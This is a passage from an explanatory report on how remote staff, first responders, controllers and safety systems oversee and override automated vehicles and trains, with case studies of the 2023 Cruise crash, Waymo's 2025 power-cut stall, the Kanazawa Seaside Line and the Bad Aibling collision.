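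In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car had enough information to stay put. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and recorded the Nissan hitting her, then lost track of her just before its own collision. Koopman thinks that, given this history, the car should have needed at least approval from remote staff before moving again. Exponent comes close to agreeing, writing that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

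Exponent and Koopman differ more about the first impact. Exponent believes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman stresses Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. That would have required an almost instant reaction, but the industry claims quick reactions as one of its cars' advantages.

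The pull-over shows that a fallback needs checking as much as any other manoeuvre. After hitting anything that could be a person, a car should stay where it is until somebody has looked underneath. A stationary car can cause a second crash, especially on a motorway, but the risk seems acceptable on a city street with a 25 mph limit, where other drivers can see hazard lights and stop.

The Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, similarly worried that a duty to release "manoeuvres" might suggest that the technical supervisor always had to approve some movement, even when the only safe choice was to leave the vehicle where it stood. It added that somebody should decide deliberately whether to leave the vehicle there, since a stationary vehicle is itself an obstacle.

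### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the collision, the car sent them a three-second video of it. According to Koopman's reconstruction, they had live pictures and sound within five seconds of the impact. A Cruise employee who interviewed the assistants on 10 and 12 October wrote that one saw the woman "flung onto hood" and said the bumps were visible and audible, while another saw the car already pulling over.

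Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account. It learned of the two assistants only after Cruise had cut its workforce in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw.

The assistants could not have kept the car from setting off again, because it stood still for only a twentieth of a second and sent no request for permission. On 16 October, Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car had decided on its own and that the assistants' first input came after the final stop.

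The assistants might have shortened the dragging, but not by much. Suppose an assistant needed 1.5 seconds to react and the network added 0.3 seconds. If the connection had been made at five seconds, a stop order would have reached the car at 6.8 seconds, one second after it had begun to stop by itself. If the connection had been made at three seconds, the order would have arrived one second before the car began to stop. The order would have mattered more if the wheels had not slipped, because the car could then have continued for up to 100 feet.

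Exponent attributes the classification of the crash as a "minor collision" to the car's own collision detection. Notes from a Cruise meeting on 3 October propose a different explanation for NHTSA, that remote assistance had classified the crash and the car had therefore pulled over. This is very unlikely, since nobody in Arizona could have watched and classified a crash in under two seconds.

The assistants had information that could have helped Cruise afterwards. The company's communications team told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote assistance centre's data that the car had probably moved with her underneath, and senior managers discussed this in the morning. The communications team kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone had spoken to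 the assistants before the internal review a week later.

The remote link was more useful to the emergency services. At 9:37 p.m., a remote assistant spoke through the car to first responders, who asked for the car to stay where it was.

### Penalties for the crash and for the reporting

Cruise lost its permit largely because of what it had failed to tell officials. At briefings on 3 October, its staff showed several authorities a 45-second video that included the dragging, but they waited for questions instead of bringing it up themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA and acknowledged it only in the third, the 30-day report.

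The consequences fall into two groups, although they overlap:

- **For incomplete reporting.** On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation in California. It complained that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that it had learned of it from another agency. On 1 December the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered a settlement on 5 January 2024.
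- **For the crash itself.** NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and a safety recall followed. The DMV's order also criticised the pull-over, which it said had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it.

Smart Cities Dive reported that by late January the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, were also investigating. Cruise halted its public robotaxi service for an extended period, replaced many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 per cent. These measures did not compensate the woman, whose claim for damages was separate.

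Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound" but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. Its conclusion about intent is therefore weaker evidence than Exponent's timings, which come from data the car recorded.

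### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and police directed traffic by hand. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that this is safest. Waymo introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution and says they worked in smaller outages. In this outage, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

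Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests that the software could usually handle them. But the company gave no figures for how many cars got stuck or for how long.

A small shortage of staff can soon cause long delays. In an invented example, 20 assistants answer a total of 40 requests a minute, while the cars send 50 a minute. The backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request waits 7.5 minutes for an assistant. The same would happen in any control room that receives requests faster than it can answer them. One assistant can serve dozens of cars only if they need help at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem within minutes.

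Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as an independent case. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive could release a car that is still blocked by another.

Waymo eventually paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began sending them information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the city and update its training for first responders.

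Sending the cars this information should shorten the queue because fewer of them will ask for help. But it removes a human check on junctions where a police officer may be directing traffic. Waymo could keep the check by letting one assistant confirm a dark junction for every car that arrives in the next few minutes. Assistants would then have many fewer requests to answer, but a wrong answer would affect all those cars. A car could also wait at the kerb instead of in the lane, so a slow answer would delay only its own passengers.

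Koopman said in the Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. That would be a harder test than the outage, because an earthquake could also disable the mobile network, and then no car would get an answer however many assistants were on duty.

### What responders can order in California and Texas

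California's new rules follow years of problems with driverless cars. Koopman writes that Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency responders before the October crash. In August 2023 one of them collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the DMV then asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

The California Legislature's *AB1777* (2026), a bill from the 2023–2024 session, set out new duties for manufacturers of driverless vehicles. The DMV adopted its detailed regulations on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Together with the bill, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes four powers:

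- **Talking to the company.** Every car needs a two-way voice device that connects responders nearby with a remote human operator, and the manufacturer must keep a dedicated emergency telephone line. The company has 30 seconds to respond.
- **Clearing an area.** An emergency official can send the manufacturer a geofencing message, an order that marks out an area on the map. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
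- **Moving the car by hand.** Manufacturers must give first responders access to manual override systems. They must also update their plans for dealing with responders every year.
- **Recording a violation.** If a driverless car commits a moving violation, police can issue a Notice of AV Noncompliance to its manufacturer.

The voice link works best for a car that has already stopped. A robotaxi moving at 10 mph covers about 134 metres in 30 seconds, so a firefighter who sees one heading for a hose cannot wait for somebody to answer. The car itself has to recognise the hose or the firefighter's raised hand.

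The geofencing order covers a whole fleet, so during the power cut an order to avoid the blacked-out districts could have kept more cars from driving into them. An order to leave would have done less for cars already stuck there. It also carries the same risk as Cruise's pull-over, because it requires a stationary car to move. A car with somebody trapped underneath must stay where it is, even if the fire brigade has ordered all cars out of the district. The bill requires the manufacturer to direct its fleet, which seems to leave room for each car to check that it can move safely.

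It is unclear whether the notices will change much. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He sees some merit in the argument that counting the notices is enough, but says what matters is what happens as a result. A public count would at least help outsiders compare companies.

Inside Global Tech notes that federal law may also preempt (override) the state's voice device rule, because the rule is a design requirement and NHTSA regulates vehicle design. If a manufacturer challenged the rule on this ground, responders could lose their most direct link to the company. The rules on the telephone line and geofencing orders are less open to this challenge because they regulate how the company operates.

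Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Licensing lets the state stop a company from operating, a penalty the company cannot treat as a running cost. But a response plan helps a firefighter at the scene only if it provides a quick way to reach somebody who can stop or move the car.

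### Police signals in German law

Germany debated the same problem before any driverless vehicle could operate under its new law. In March 2021 the Bundesrat asked Parliament to add police signals to the list of things the vehicle's equipment must be able to handle. The vehicle would have to observe the signs and directions of police officers, and make way for emergency vehicles using a blue light and siren.

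The Bundesrat acknowledged that the general duty to obey traffic law already covered both, but it wanted an explicit rule because an ambulance depends on other vehicles clearing the road immediately, and because an officer's signals require the vehicle to respond to the situation. The argument is sensible, since a manufacturer could otherwise pass a long series of tests with traffic lights and road signs without showing that the vehicle can interpret signals from an officer in the middle of a junction.

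### Telling an officer from an impostor

A camera detects only clothing and gestures, and anyone can buy a reflective vest. A robber wearing one could wave a robotaxi into an alley, and a prankster could make it drive in circles.

The car can look for other signs of a genuine officer, such as a patrol car with flashing lights, a dark traffic signal or other drivers obeying the same gestures. Together, these are harder to fake than a vest. However, a real officer may arrive alone and on foot, so a strict test would make the car ignore many people it should obey.

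Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who direct a robotaxi is an impostor, and that the car's test catches 90 per cent of impostors but wrongly rejects 2 per cent of genuine officers. In 10,000 encounters, the test would catch nine impostors and reject about 200 officers, or about 22 officers for every impostor caught. A suspicious result should therefore lead the car to slow down and call for help instead of ignoring the person.

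The voice link allows a better check. The officer speaks through the car to a remote assistant, who calls the police control room on a number the company already has. A name and badge number given at the window prove little, but the control room can confirm that it has an officer at that junction. The call might take a minute or more, which is acceptable for a stationary car but too slow for one in moving traffic.

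A digital signature would be faster. The officer's radio or phone would hold a secret key and use it to sign a short message containing the order, the time and the place. The car would check the signature with a matching public key. The time and place would let the car reject a valid order that someone had recorded and replayed later or elsewhere. But police forces would have to issue the devices, block stolen ones and cooperate with every manufacturer, and an officer from another city might still be unable to send an order the car could verify.

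The proof a car requires should depend on what the person wants it to do. A car would stop for anyone standing in front of it, so it makes little sense to require identification before it obeys a signal to stop. A uniform and a plausible scene could be enough for the car to move slowly along a visibly clear lane. Before it drives into an alley, unlocks its doors or hands over manual control, the car should wait for a signature or for the control room's confirmation. Briggs and Scheutz's robot similarly accepted some orders only from people in certain roles, but it did not have to judge from clothing who held those roles.

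### When the officer and the assistant disagree

An officer directing traffic has legal authority and can see the whole junction without delay, while a remote assistant is giving a company's advice. During a power cut, an assistant might correctly confirm that the traffic lights are off and that the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop. But if an officer is holding back the car's lane, the car should wait.

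| Officer signals | Assistant advises | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Go | Stay, and show the assistant the image of the officer |
| Go | Stay | Stay for the moment, and open the voice link so that they can talk |
| Turn left | Go straight on | Turn left if the way is clear; otherwise wait |
| Go | Go, but the car detects a person in its path | Stay |

The second case is the hardest because the assistant may know something the officer doesn't. At Fifth and Market, an officer arriving on the driver's side might have wanted the lane cleared, while an assistant who had heard the bumps would have had good reason to keep the car still. Once the two have spoken, the officer's decision should normally stand. The car should still check its path before moving, because the officer may not be able to see under it.

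The car will sometimes mistake someone, such as a man hailing a taxi, for an officer. An assistant then has to be able to correct it, but the assistant could give a wrong answer, as happened in Austin. It would be safer for the car to ask the assistant "Is this person directing traffic?" than to ask whether it may go.

Waiting can be riskier than moving. If the car is blocking a fire engine or standing on a tram line, it should follow a clear signal to move without waiting for the two people to agree, provided it detects nobody in the way.

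### What a passenger can command

Passengers have the least control over a robotaxi's driving, even though they are most at risk from it. Besides choosing the destination, they can at most end the ride early, which some services allow, or order a stop, which German law allows. Nobody expects them to approve a manoeuvre or judge whether the car may cross a solid line.

This division is harder to accept when someone outside the car threatens the passenger. The car will not drive at people standing in front of it, and letting a passenger order it to do so would be dangerous. Remote staff can call the police and look for a way out behind the car. They should not be able to switch off its protection for pedestrians on the word of a frightened passenger, who may have misread the scene.

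On 30 July 2026 federal regulators allowed Zoox to charge for rides in cars without a steering wheel, once it has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) adds that NHTSA's June proposal to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence that its cars could operate safely on public roads.

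Removing the steering wheel affects firefighters more than back-seat passengers, because a firefighter can no longer climb in and drive the car out of the way. A car without one would need another device to meet California's requirement for manual override access, perhaps like the short-range remote control that staff in Germany are allowed to use at walking pace.

If a car has no brake pedal, an occupant can stop it only with whatever control the manufacturer provides. A stop button that sends a request to the driving software may fail when the software does. A button with its own connection to the brakes would keep working, but it could let a passenger stop the car in a tunnel.

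The Cruise car had nobody on board. If a passenger had felt the bumps and pressed such a button 1.5 seconds after the car set off again, the car would have started braking about 2.5 seconds before its software applied the brakes.

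## Driverless metros: how the signalling refuses the control room

On a driverless metro, equipment along the track can refuse a request from the control room as well as stop a train.

The Copenhagen metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2002. Ørestad Development Corporation's *Copenhagen's Metro*, a brochure from before the opening, divides the control system into three parts:

- Automatic train supervision follows all the trains, coordinates the traffic and supplies the control room's screens.
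- Automatic train operation is the autopilot. It starts the train, stops it at stations and works the doors.
- Automatic train protection prevents collisions, excessive speed and movements over wrongly set points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another.

### A request for an occupied track

Beyond Christianshavn station, the line splits into branches to Vestamager and the airport. Trains heading into the city from these branches have to merge. Suppose a train from the airport breaks down on the points where the branches meet, and a controller misreads the screen and requests a route over the same points for a train waiting at Islands Brygge, on the other branch.

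The supervision system turns the controller's click into a request and passes it on. It may display a warning first, but safety doesn't depend on the warning.

The interlocking then checks that no other train holds a route that crosses or joins the requested one, that the sections along the way are empty, and that the points are locked in the right position. The request fails because the train is on the points, so the interlocking sets no new route and keeps the points locked. If the controller clicks again, the result is the same.

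Automatic train protection enforces this refusal on board the waiting train. It lets the train travel only to the end of the clear track on its route, and brakes if the train is about to go further. If a fault in the autopilot started the train anyway, the protection would stop it before it reached the points.

Not every operator divides these systems the same way. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, lists the interlockings of the Paris metro as a separate family from the driving and protection systems, while the Copenhagen brochure includes the check on the points in protection. In both cities the controller's request has to pass the same checks.

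According to Rail Engineer, Copenhagen's system sends movement commands to the trains as digital codes through track circuits. A track circuit feeds a current through the rails of one section to a receiver. When a train enters, its axles connect the two rails and the current no longer reaches the receiver, so the system treats the section as occupied. A power failure or a broken cable normally has the same effect, so most faults of this kind delay trains rather than cause collisions.

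The rule of one train per section has exceptions. Around stations, Copenhagen's system adds a "floating" block, a protected zone that moves with the train. This lets the next train come closer while the first is still leaving the platform. It also makes the protection more complicated, because the system has to track each train's position within a section.

### How much clear track a train needs

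The protection has to start braking long before the end of the permitted distance. Copenhagen's trains have a top speed of 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, according to Metroselskabet's *Rolling stock, train systems and signalling*. Suppose a train's brakes guarantee a deceleration of 1 m/s² and the system needs 2 seconds to detect the danger and apply them. The train then needs

22.2 × 2 + 22.2² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 291 metres.

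The first term is the distance it covers during the delay, about 44 metres, and the second is the braking distance, about 247 metres. The system therefore grants no movement at 80 km/h that leaves less than 291 metres of clear track. It can still let the train continue more slowly:

| Clear track ahead | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 291 m | 80 km/h |
| 200 m | 65 km/h |
| 100 m | 44 km/h |
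| 50 m | 30 km/h |

As the train approaches the end of its permission, the speed limit falls continuously. The autopilot normally keeps the train below this limit. If the autopilot fails to slow the train, the protection system applies the brakes.

The guaranteed deceleration has to be a value that the train achieves even in poor conditions. If wet rails reduced the actual deceleration to 0.7 m/s², the train would need 397 metres to stop. It would overrun the permitted distance by about 106 metres because the protection's calculation, though correct, used too high a deceleration. The protection also needs the train's position, so each train in Copenhagen carries several odometers and compares their readings.

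The calculation does not count on the train ahead moving any further, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formula for cars allows for the movement of the car in front. A metro can work with this stricter rule because its trains run far enough apart. Even at Copenhagen's shortest interval of 95 seconds, trains travelling at their average speed of 40 km/h are more than a kilometre apart.

### Systems that ask and systems that must be proven safe

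The Copenhagen brochure calls automatic train protection the only safety-critical part of the three, and the only one that "must be guaranteed never to fail". The autopilot and the supervision system can request a movement but can't authorise one. If there is an error in either, the protection should intervene before it leads to an accident.

No equipment can be guaranteed never to fail, so engineers use safety integrity levels. The standard IEC 61508 defines four levels by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function in continuous use, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 less than one in 100 million.

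RailwayNews' *The Umbrella System* places automatic train protection at safety integrity level 4 and classes automatic train operation as not critical to safety. Interlockings normally have to meet level 4 as well, while supervision systems usually have a much lower rating or none.

Fifty trains that each run 20 hours a day accumulate 365,000 hours a year. With one protection unit per train, the fleet would have nearly four failures a year at the highest failure rate that level 1 allows, and one in about 270 years at the highest rate that level 4 allows.

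Engineers cannot establish such a rate by testing the equipment, since 100 million hours is more than 11,000 years. Besides duplicating computers and analysing faults, they can use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program has a certain property. Bonvoisin describes a method that examines the possible states of a digital design to prove that a safety property holds for all possible inputs. For an interlocking, the property might be that conflicting routes are never set at the same time.

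"All possible inputs" includes every possible request from the control room, so the proof doesn't depend on the controller being awake, competent or honest, or on the screen displaying the right train. The controller's screen can therefore be one of the systems that can only send requests. It runs complicated software with maps, timetables and alarms, which would be very expensive to prove safe and to prove again after each update. An error on the screen can stop the line, but it should not cause a collision while the protection is working.

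That last condition matters because, when the protection has failed and staff move a train by hand, the controller may have to rely on the display to know where the other trains are. The display then partly replaces the protection, although nobody has proven the display safe.

Alstom's *Who drives the driverless train?* describes a newer design in which the control centre sends the destination directly to the train, which then moves the points itself without going through an interlocking. Conflicts still have to be checked for, and the equipment that takes over this check, on the train or elsewhere, has to meet the same standard of proof as the interlocking did.

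### What the control room can order

The brochure describes a control room with four to five people on duty around the clock. Typically, two of them control the traffic, one deals with passengers and stewards, and one looks after the power supply, the other technical systems and the maintenance centre. On a typical driverless metro, the signalling treats their commands in three ways:

| Command from the control room | Response |
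|---|---|
| Stop one train or all of them | Always possible |
| Cut the traction power | Always possible |
| Hold a train at a platform with its doors open | Always possible |
| Restart a train after a fault | Only by a procedure, once staff know the cause |
| Have someone drive a train manually | Only by a procedure, usually at low speed |
| Send a train past a failed signal | Only by a procedure, with the driver ready to stop for anything in sight |
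| Set a route that conflicts with another | Refused |
| Send a train into a section that the protection has closed to it | Refused |
| Start a train with an unlocked door | Refused |

The first three commands need no check, just as a driverless vehicle in Germany must obey any command to stop. But a stop can leave passengers in a tunnel. In Copenhagen, they would evacuate mainly by walking between the rails, next to a 750-volt power rail, so the control room has to cut the power before they get out. Cutting the power alone does not stop a moving train, which can coast until its brakes act.

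The procedures let staff set the rule aside, because otherwise a train would be stranded whenever a track circuit failed. According to Metro Service, which operates the Copenhagen metro, its stewards travel among the passengers and can drive the trains manually. A steward at the front can see along the track, which a controller at a desk cannot. But the procedures also remove part of the protection, and staff have caused serious accidents by bypassing protection.

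METRO Magazine writes that people can control Copenhagen's trains manually from the control centre if necessary. This probably means setting routes and releasing trains by hand instead of leaving both to the timetable, in which case the controller would still be sending requests to the protection system. If it meant moving a train from the desk with the protection system switched off, the last three rows of the table would not apply.

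### The Kanazawa Seaside Line, 2019

On 1 June 2019 a driverless train left Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama, Japan, in the wrong direction. Shin-Sugita is a terminus, and the train hit the buffers at the end of the track at 25 km/h. The impact injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to one broken wire. The motor controller set the direction of travel according to which of two wires had power, one for outbound and one for inbound. The outbound wire had been touching a steel edge, probably since manufacture, and vibration wore through its insulation.

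The outbound wire broke less than an hour before the accident, during an outbound trip, and nobody noticed. When neither wire had power, the motor controller kept the last direction in its memory, which was still outbound, the correct one. The return trip used the intact inbound wire. At Shin-Sugita the train had to go outbound again, but neither wire had power, so the motor controller still had "inbound" in its memory.

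Several other devices could have stopped the train, but each lacked the information it needed:

| Equipment | What it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direction check at the station | Different wires, which select the cab at the front | Registered "outbound" and let the train leave |
| Motor controller | The two direction wires, both dead | Drove inbound from memory |
| Detector for backward movement | The same dead wires | Had no direction to compare with the wheels |
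| Speed control | An antenna in the leading outbound car | Allowed 40 km/h |

The speed control had a stricter limit for the track next to the buffers, but only the antenna at the other end of the train was active. The antenna would have had to travel 24.586 metres backwards to reach that stretch. The train hit the buffers after 24.5 metres. The buffers could stop a train travelling at up to 10 km/h.

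The three dispatchers could not have prevented the collision. They could stop any train or all of them, but they received no alarm before departure, and only about eight seconds passed between the first movement and the impact. They learned of the accident when their display showed that an emergency brake had been applied and a passenger called from the train.

Apart from the broken wire, the devices worked as designed but, as in Austin, acted on false information. A more reliable detector would not have helped, because it would still have compared the wheels with a direction signal that wasn't there. A safety integrity level covers how rarely a device fails to do its specified job, but here the specification left out the dangerous case.

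The train's designers originally intended the station to receive the state of the two direction wires. They changed this because a train sometimes reverses a little to correct its position at a platform, and the reported direction would then have disagreed with the command. The change prevented this nuisance error, but it probably also removed the comparison that would have kept the train at Shin-Sugita.

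The investigators looked at six other Japanese operators of driverless lines. All six avoided this mistake by comparing several sources of information about direction and not letting a train move if they did not match. The motor controllers on the line's own older trains had no such memory, so those trains would probably have stayed at the platform if the wire had broken.

The companies had held 63 meetings about the design, but had not settled who was responsible for making the parts work together. The train's manufacturer regarded the detector for backward movement as an important safeguard, but the detector's supplier called it a subsidiary function and not part of the train protection.

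After the accident, the operator made three changes that would each have mattered at Shin-Sugita. The station now receives the state of the two wires that control the motors. The motors run only if exactly one of those wires has power. If the wheels turn while neither wire has power, the emergency brake comes on.

### Why this suits track better than streets

Rails let engineers list the dangerous combinations of routes in advance. A junction with six routes has 15 pairs, and engineers can decide for each pair whether two trains could collide. At a street junction, a pedestrian can cross at any angle and a van can stop in the middle, so nobody can draw up a complete list.

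Every train on a metro is part of the signalling system, so a missing signal can mean "stop". On a street, most of the people and objects a car has to avoid transmit nothing, and a car that stopped whenever a signal was missing would never move. Austin's school buses could broadcast that their stop arms are out, and that might have corrected the agent's wrong answer. But if a bus's transmitter broke, a car would receive nothing from it, just as it would on an empty road.

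Stopping is also safer on a railway than on a road. When a metro train stops, the train protection system keeps the next train out of its section, whereas a car that stops in a live lane depends on the drivers behind it to notice.

These advantages come partly from fences and doors. Copenhagen's trains run separately from other traffic, and glass screens at the tunnel stations keep people off the track. A track circuit normally detects a train but not a person or a fallen branch. When the Danish Ministry of Transport studied converting Copenhagen's suburban trains to driverless operation, it therefore included a system that detects objects on the track and can trigger an emergency stop. The study found that other driverless railways with such systems are at least as safe at the platforms. On open country lines with level crossings, detection would have to cover a much larger area.

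### Driving main-line trains from a distance

Main-line railways in Europe are testing a different arrangement, in which a driver in an office directly controls the train's traction and brakes. Most of this work concerns empty trains moving between stations and depots. These trips are short, and drivers spend much of their time waiting or travelling to the next train.

The Dutch passenger operator NS and the train manufacturer CAF drove empty trains remotely, partly on main lines. In *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026) consider the technology promising but the tests uneconomic, because a second driver still had to be on the train. Among other things, the remote driver had no safety radio link to the signaller. The signaller directs trains from the control centre and must be able to reach whoever is driving, for example to warn of a person on the track.

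Funke and colleagues say a train can run without a driver on board only if it has such a voice link and an emergency brake that comes on automatically when the data connection fails. Unlike a remotely driven car in Germany, a train can brake where it is, provided the signalling protects it from other trains.

How much a train can refuse depends on the track. On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard protection system for main lines, the system brakes if a remote driver goes too fast or too far, much as it would for a driver in the cab. Shunting yards generally do not have ETCS, so a remote driver has less protection against mistakes there. Funke and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting remote driving in depots, then extending it to main-line trains without passengers, and finally to those with passengers. This seems reasonable because trains move slowly in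 depots and few outsiders are about.

Remote operators lose the view from the cab. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (2026) found that they also miss the physical feel of the train's movement. To partly compensate, it recommends displaying the speed in the centre of their view, to a tenth of a kilometre per hour.

In another Dutch field study, the train drove automatically while a person at a desk supervised it. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) describes a button for switching automatic driving on or off, and a keypad for confirming or correcting the signal aspect (what the signal ahead is showing). A remote driver using the keypad, like the agent in Austin, supplies information that the vehicle then acts on. If the driver enters green for a red signal, only a protection system that gets its information from the track could catch the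 mistake.

Other trials have taken place since autumn 2025:

- In September 2025, project partners tested remote and autonomous operation at Utrecht on tracks that passenger and freight trains also use, according to the European Commission.
- On 11 September 2025, the Czech company AŽD Praha presented EDITA, a passenger train with lidar and cameras, on a 24-kilometre test track. Europe's Rail calls it Europe's first autonomous passenger train to be demonstrated in an open environment.
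- On 29 January 2026, Alstom (2026) and the German operator Deutsche Bahn demonstrated a Munich commuter train that a driver controlled from a remote centre on a works track.

*ARTE*, by Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann, describes the German project of the same name, in which researchers equipped a diesel train for driverless and remote operation. The remote control was a tablet computer. The researchers tested the train on lines without ETCS, where it had to detect the signals itself, so part of the information came from its own sensors, as in a car.

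Another German project is equipping an ICE 4, a long-distance train, for remote operation from a depot in Cologne. Trenvista reports that the equipment lets one operator control several trains at once. German law forbids this for remotely driven road vehicles. Sharing an operator could be acceptable for trains that mostly drive themselves and need help one at a time, but an operator who is using cameras and brakes to drive one train through a yard cannot also watch the track ahead of another.

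Remote driving could reach regular service first in Munich. According to Rolling Stock World's *Alstom and DB test remote train control at German depot*, 100 of the city's 300 commuter trains could be equipped for it by 2028 if the project gets €25 million in funding and the necessary approvals.

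## Three railway cases in which people overrode or went around the protection

Railway procedures let staff move trains manually when the signalling has failed. In 2016, a dispatcher in Bad Aibling, Germany, used such a procedure although the signalling was working, and two trains collided. In 2021, a train's computers failed in Kuala Lumpur, and the staff who took over made mistakes that led to a collision. In 2018, control room staff deliberately wrecked a runaway train in Western Australia.

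Both trains at Bad Aibling had drivers. In Kuala Lumpur, one train had a driver and the other was running automatically. The Australian train rolled away after its driver had climbed down to secure it.

### Bad Aibling: a signal that stayed red

A single track connects Bad Aibling with Kolbermoor in Bavaria, so trains going in opposite directions have to pass each other at a station. On 9 February 2016 an eastbound and a westbound regional train were due to pass at Kolbermoor. Instead they collided head-on between the two stations, on a curve. Eleven people died, four of them train staff, and a twelfth died two months later.

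A dispatcher in Bad Aibling, the controller of a small signal box, operated the signals at both stations from a push-button panel that dated from 1977. Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the official investigation report, reconstructs the morning:

- By 6:39 a.m. the dispatcher had set a route for the westbound train through Kolbermoor and out onto the single track. He wrongly assumed that the trains would pass at Bad Aibling.
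- He then realised that they were due to pass at Kolbermoor and prepared to send the eastbound train there, but left the westbound train's route in place.
- When he tried to clear the eastbound train's signal, it stayed red, because the signalling had already reserved the line for the westbound train.
- At about 6:43 he switched on a substitute signal, a light that permits a driver to pass a red signal. The eastbound train left at 6:43:38.
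- At 6:45:02 the westbound train left Kolbermoor, on time and with a clear signal. At about the same time, the dispatcher gave the eastbound train a second substitute signal at the next red signal.
- The trains collided at 6:46:56.

The automatic train protection was working on both trains, but it stopped neither because the westbound train had a clear signal and the dispatcher had authorised the eastbound one to pass the red signals.

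The dispatcher thought the red signal was a fault. Before he used the substitute signal, he tried to release the line by pressing an auxiliary key together with the button for an eastbound signal, but this had no effect. If he had pressed the button for the westbound signal instead, he would have cancelled the reservation and turned the signal at Kolbermoor red. The rules allowed neither attempt until he had established that the line was clear.

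He was authorised to use the substitute signal on his own, but only after making sure that no opposing train had permission to enter the line. In the situation he believed he was in, he should also have ordered the eastbound driver to proceed on sight, slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle. He did neither, and relied instead on a test of the track on his panel. The rules did not allow that test while the line was reserved, and it lit up only part of the line.

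The rules did require a second check on lines like this one. A dispatcher had to tell the colleague at the next station, who then blocked the controls for opposing trains and confirmed it. But the man in Bad Aibling was also the dispatcher for Kolbermoor, so there was no second person to do this. The investigators note that the rules often still assume a dispatcher at every station. The railway had removed this check by putting several stations under one person, and had not replaced it.

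### The phone, the panel and the rules

The dispatcher confessed when his trial opened. On 5 December 2016 the court in Traunstein convicted him of 12 counts of involuntary manslaughter and 85 of negligent bodily harm, according to The Sun's *German dispatcher jailed for fatal train crash* (2016). DW's *Bad Aibling dispatcher handed jail time* (2016) reports a sentence of three and a half years. The prosecution had asked for four years, and the maximum was five.

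Much of the trial concerned an online game he had played on his phone while on duty, which the rules forbade. The court's expert calculated that he had actively played for about 22 of the 31 minutes before the connection ended at 6:40:47, so he was no longer playing when he gave the substitute signals. But the expert thought it highly probable that the game had reduced his attention and memory for his work, because an intensive game continues to affect the mind for some time. On this reasoning, the game could have contributed to all his mistakes, including those he made after he stopped playing.

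According to Stol.it, his lawyers argued that the trial had not proved beyond doubt that the game caused the chain of errors. They wanted a suspended sentence, or at most two and a half years in prison.

The accident investigators, who do not assess guilt or liability, could not determine whether he would have forgotten the westbound train's route without the phone. An analysis they commissioned from the Technical University of Braunschweig found that the game had contributed directly to his confusion about where the trains would pass. Pachl (2019), in *Aus Ereignissen lernen*, criticises the criminal case for focusing one-sidedly on the phone and argues that distraction alone doesn't explain the accident. Pachl belongs to the institute that carried out the analysis, so this does not independently confirm its findings.

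His criticism is still persuasive. The phone may well explain how a man could forget a route he had set a few minutes earlier, but it explains less well why the red signal did not remind him. The panel and the rules also contributed to that.

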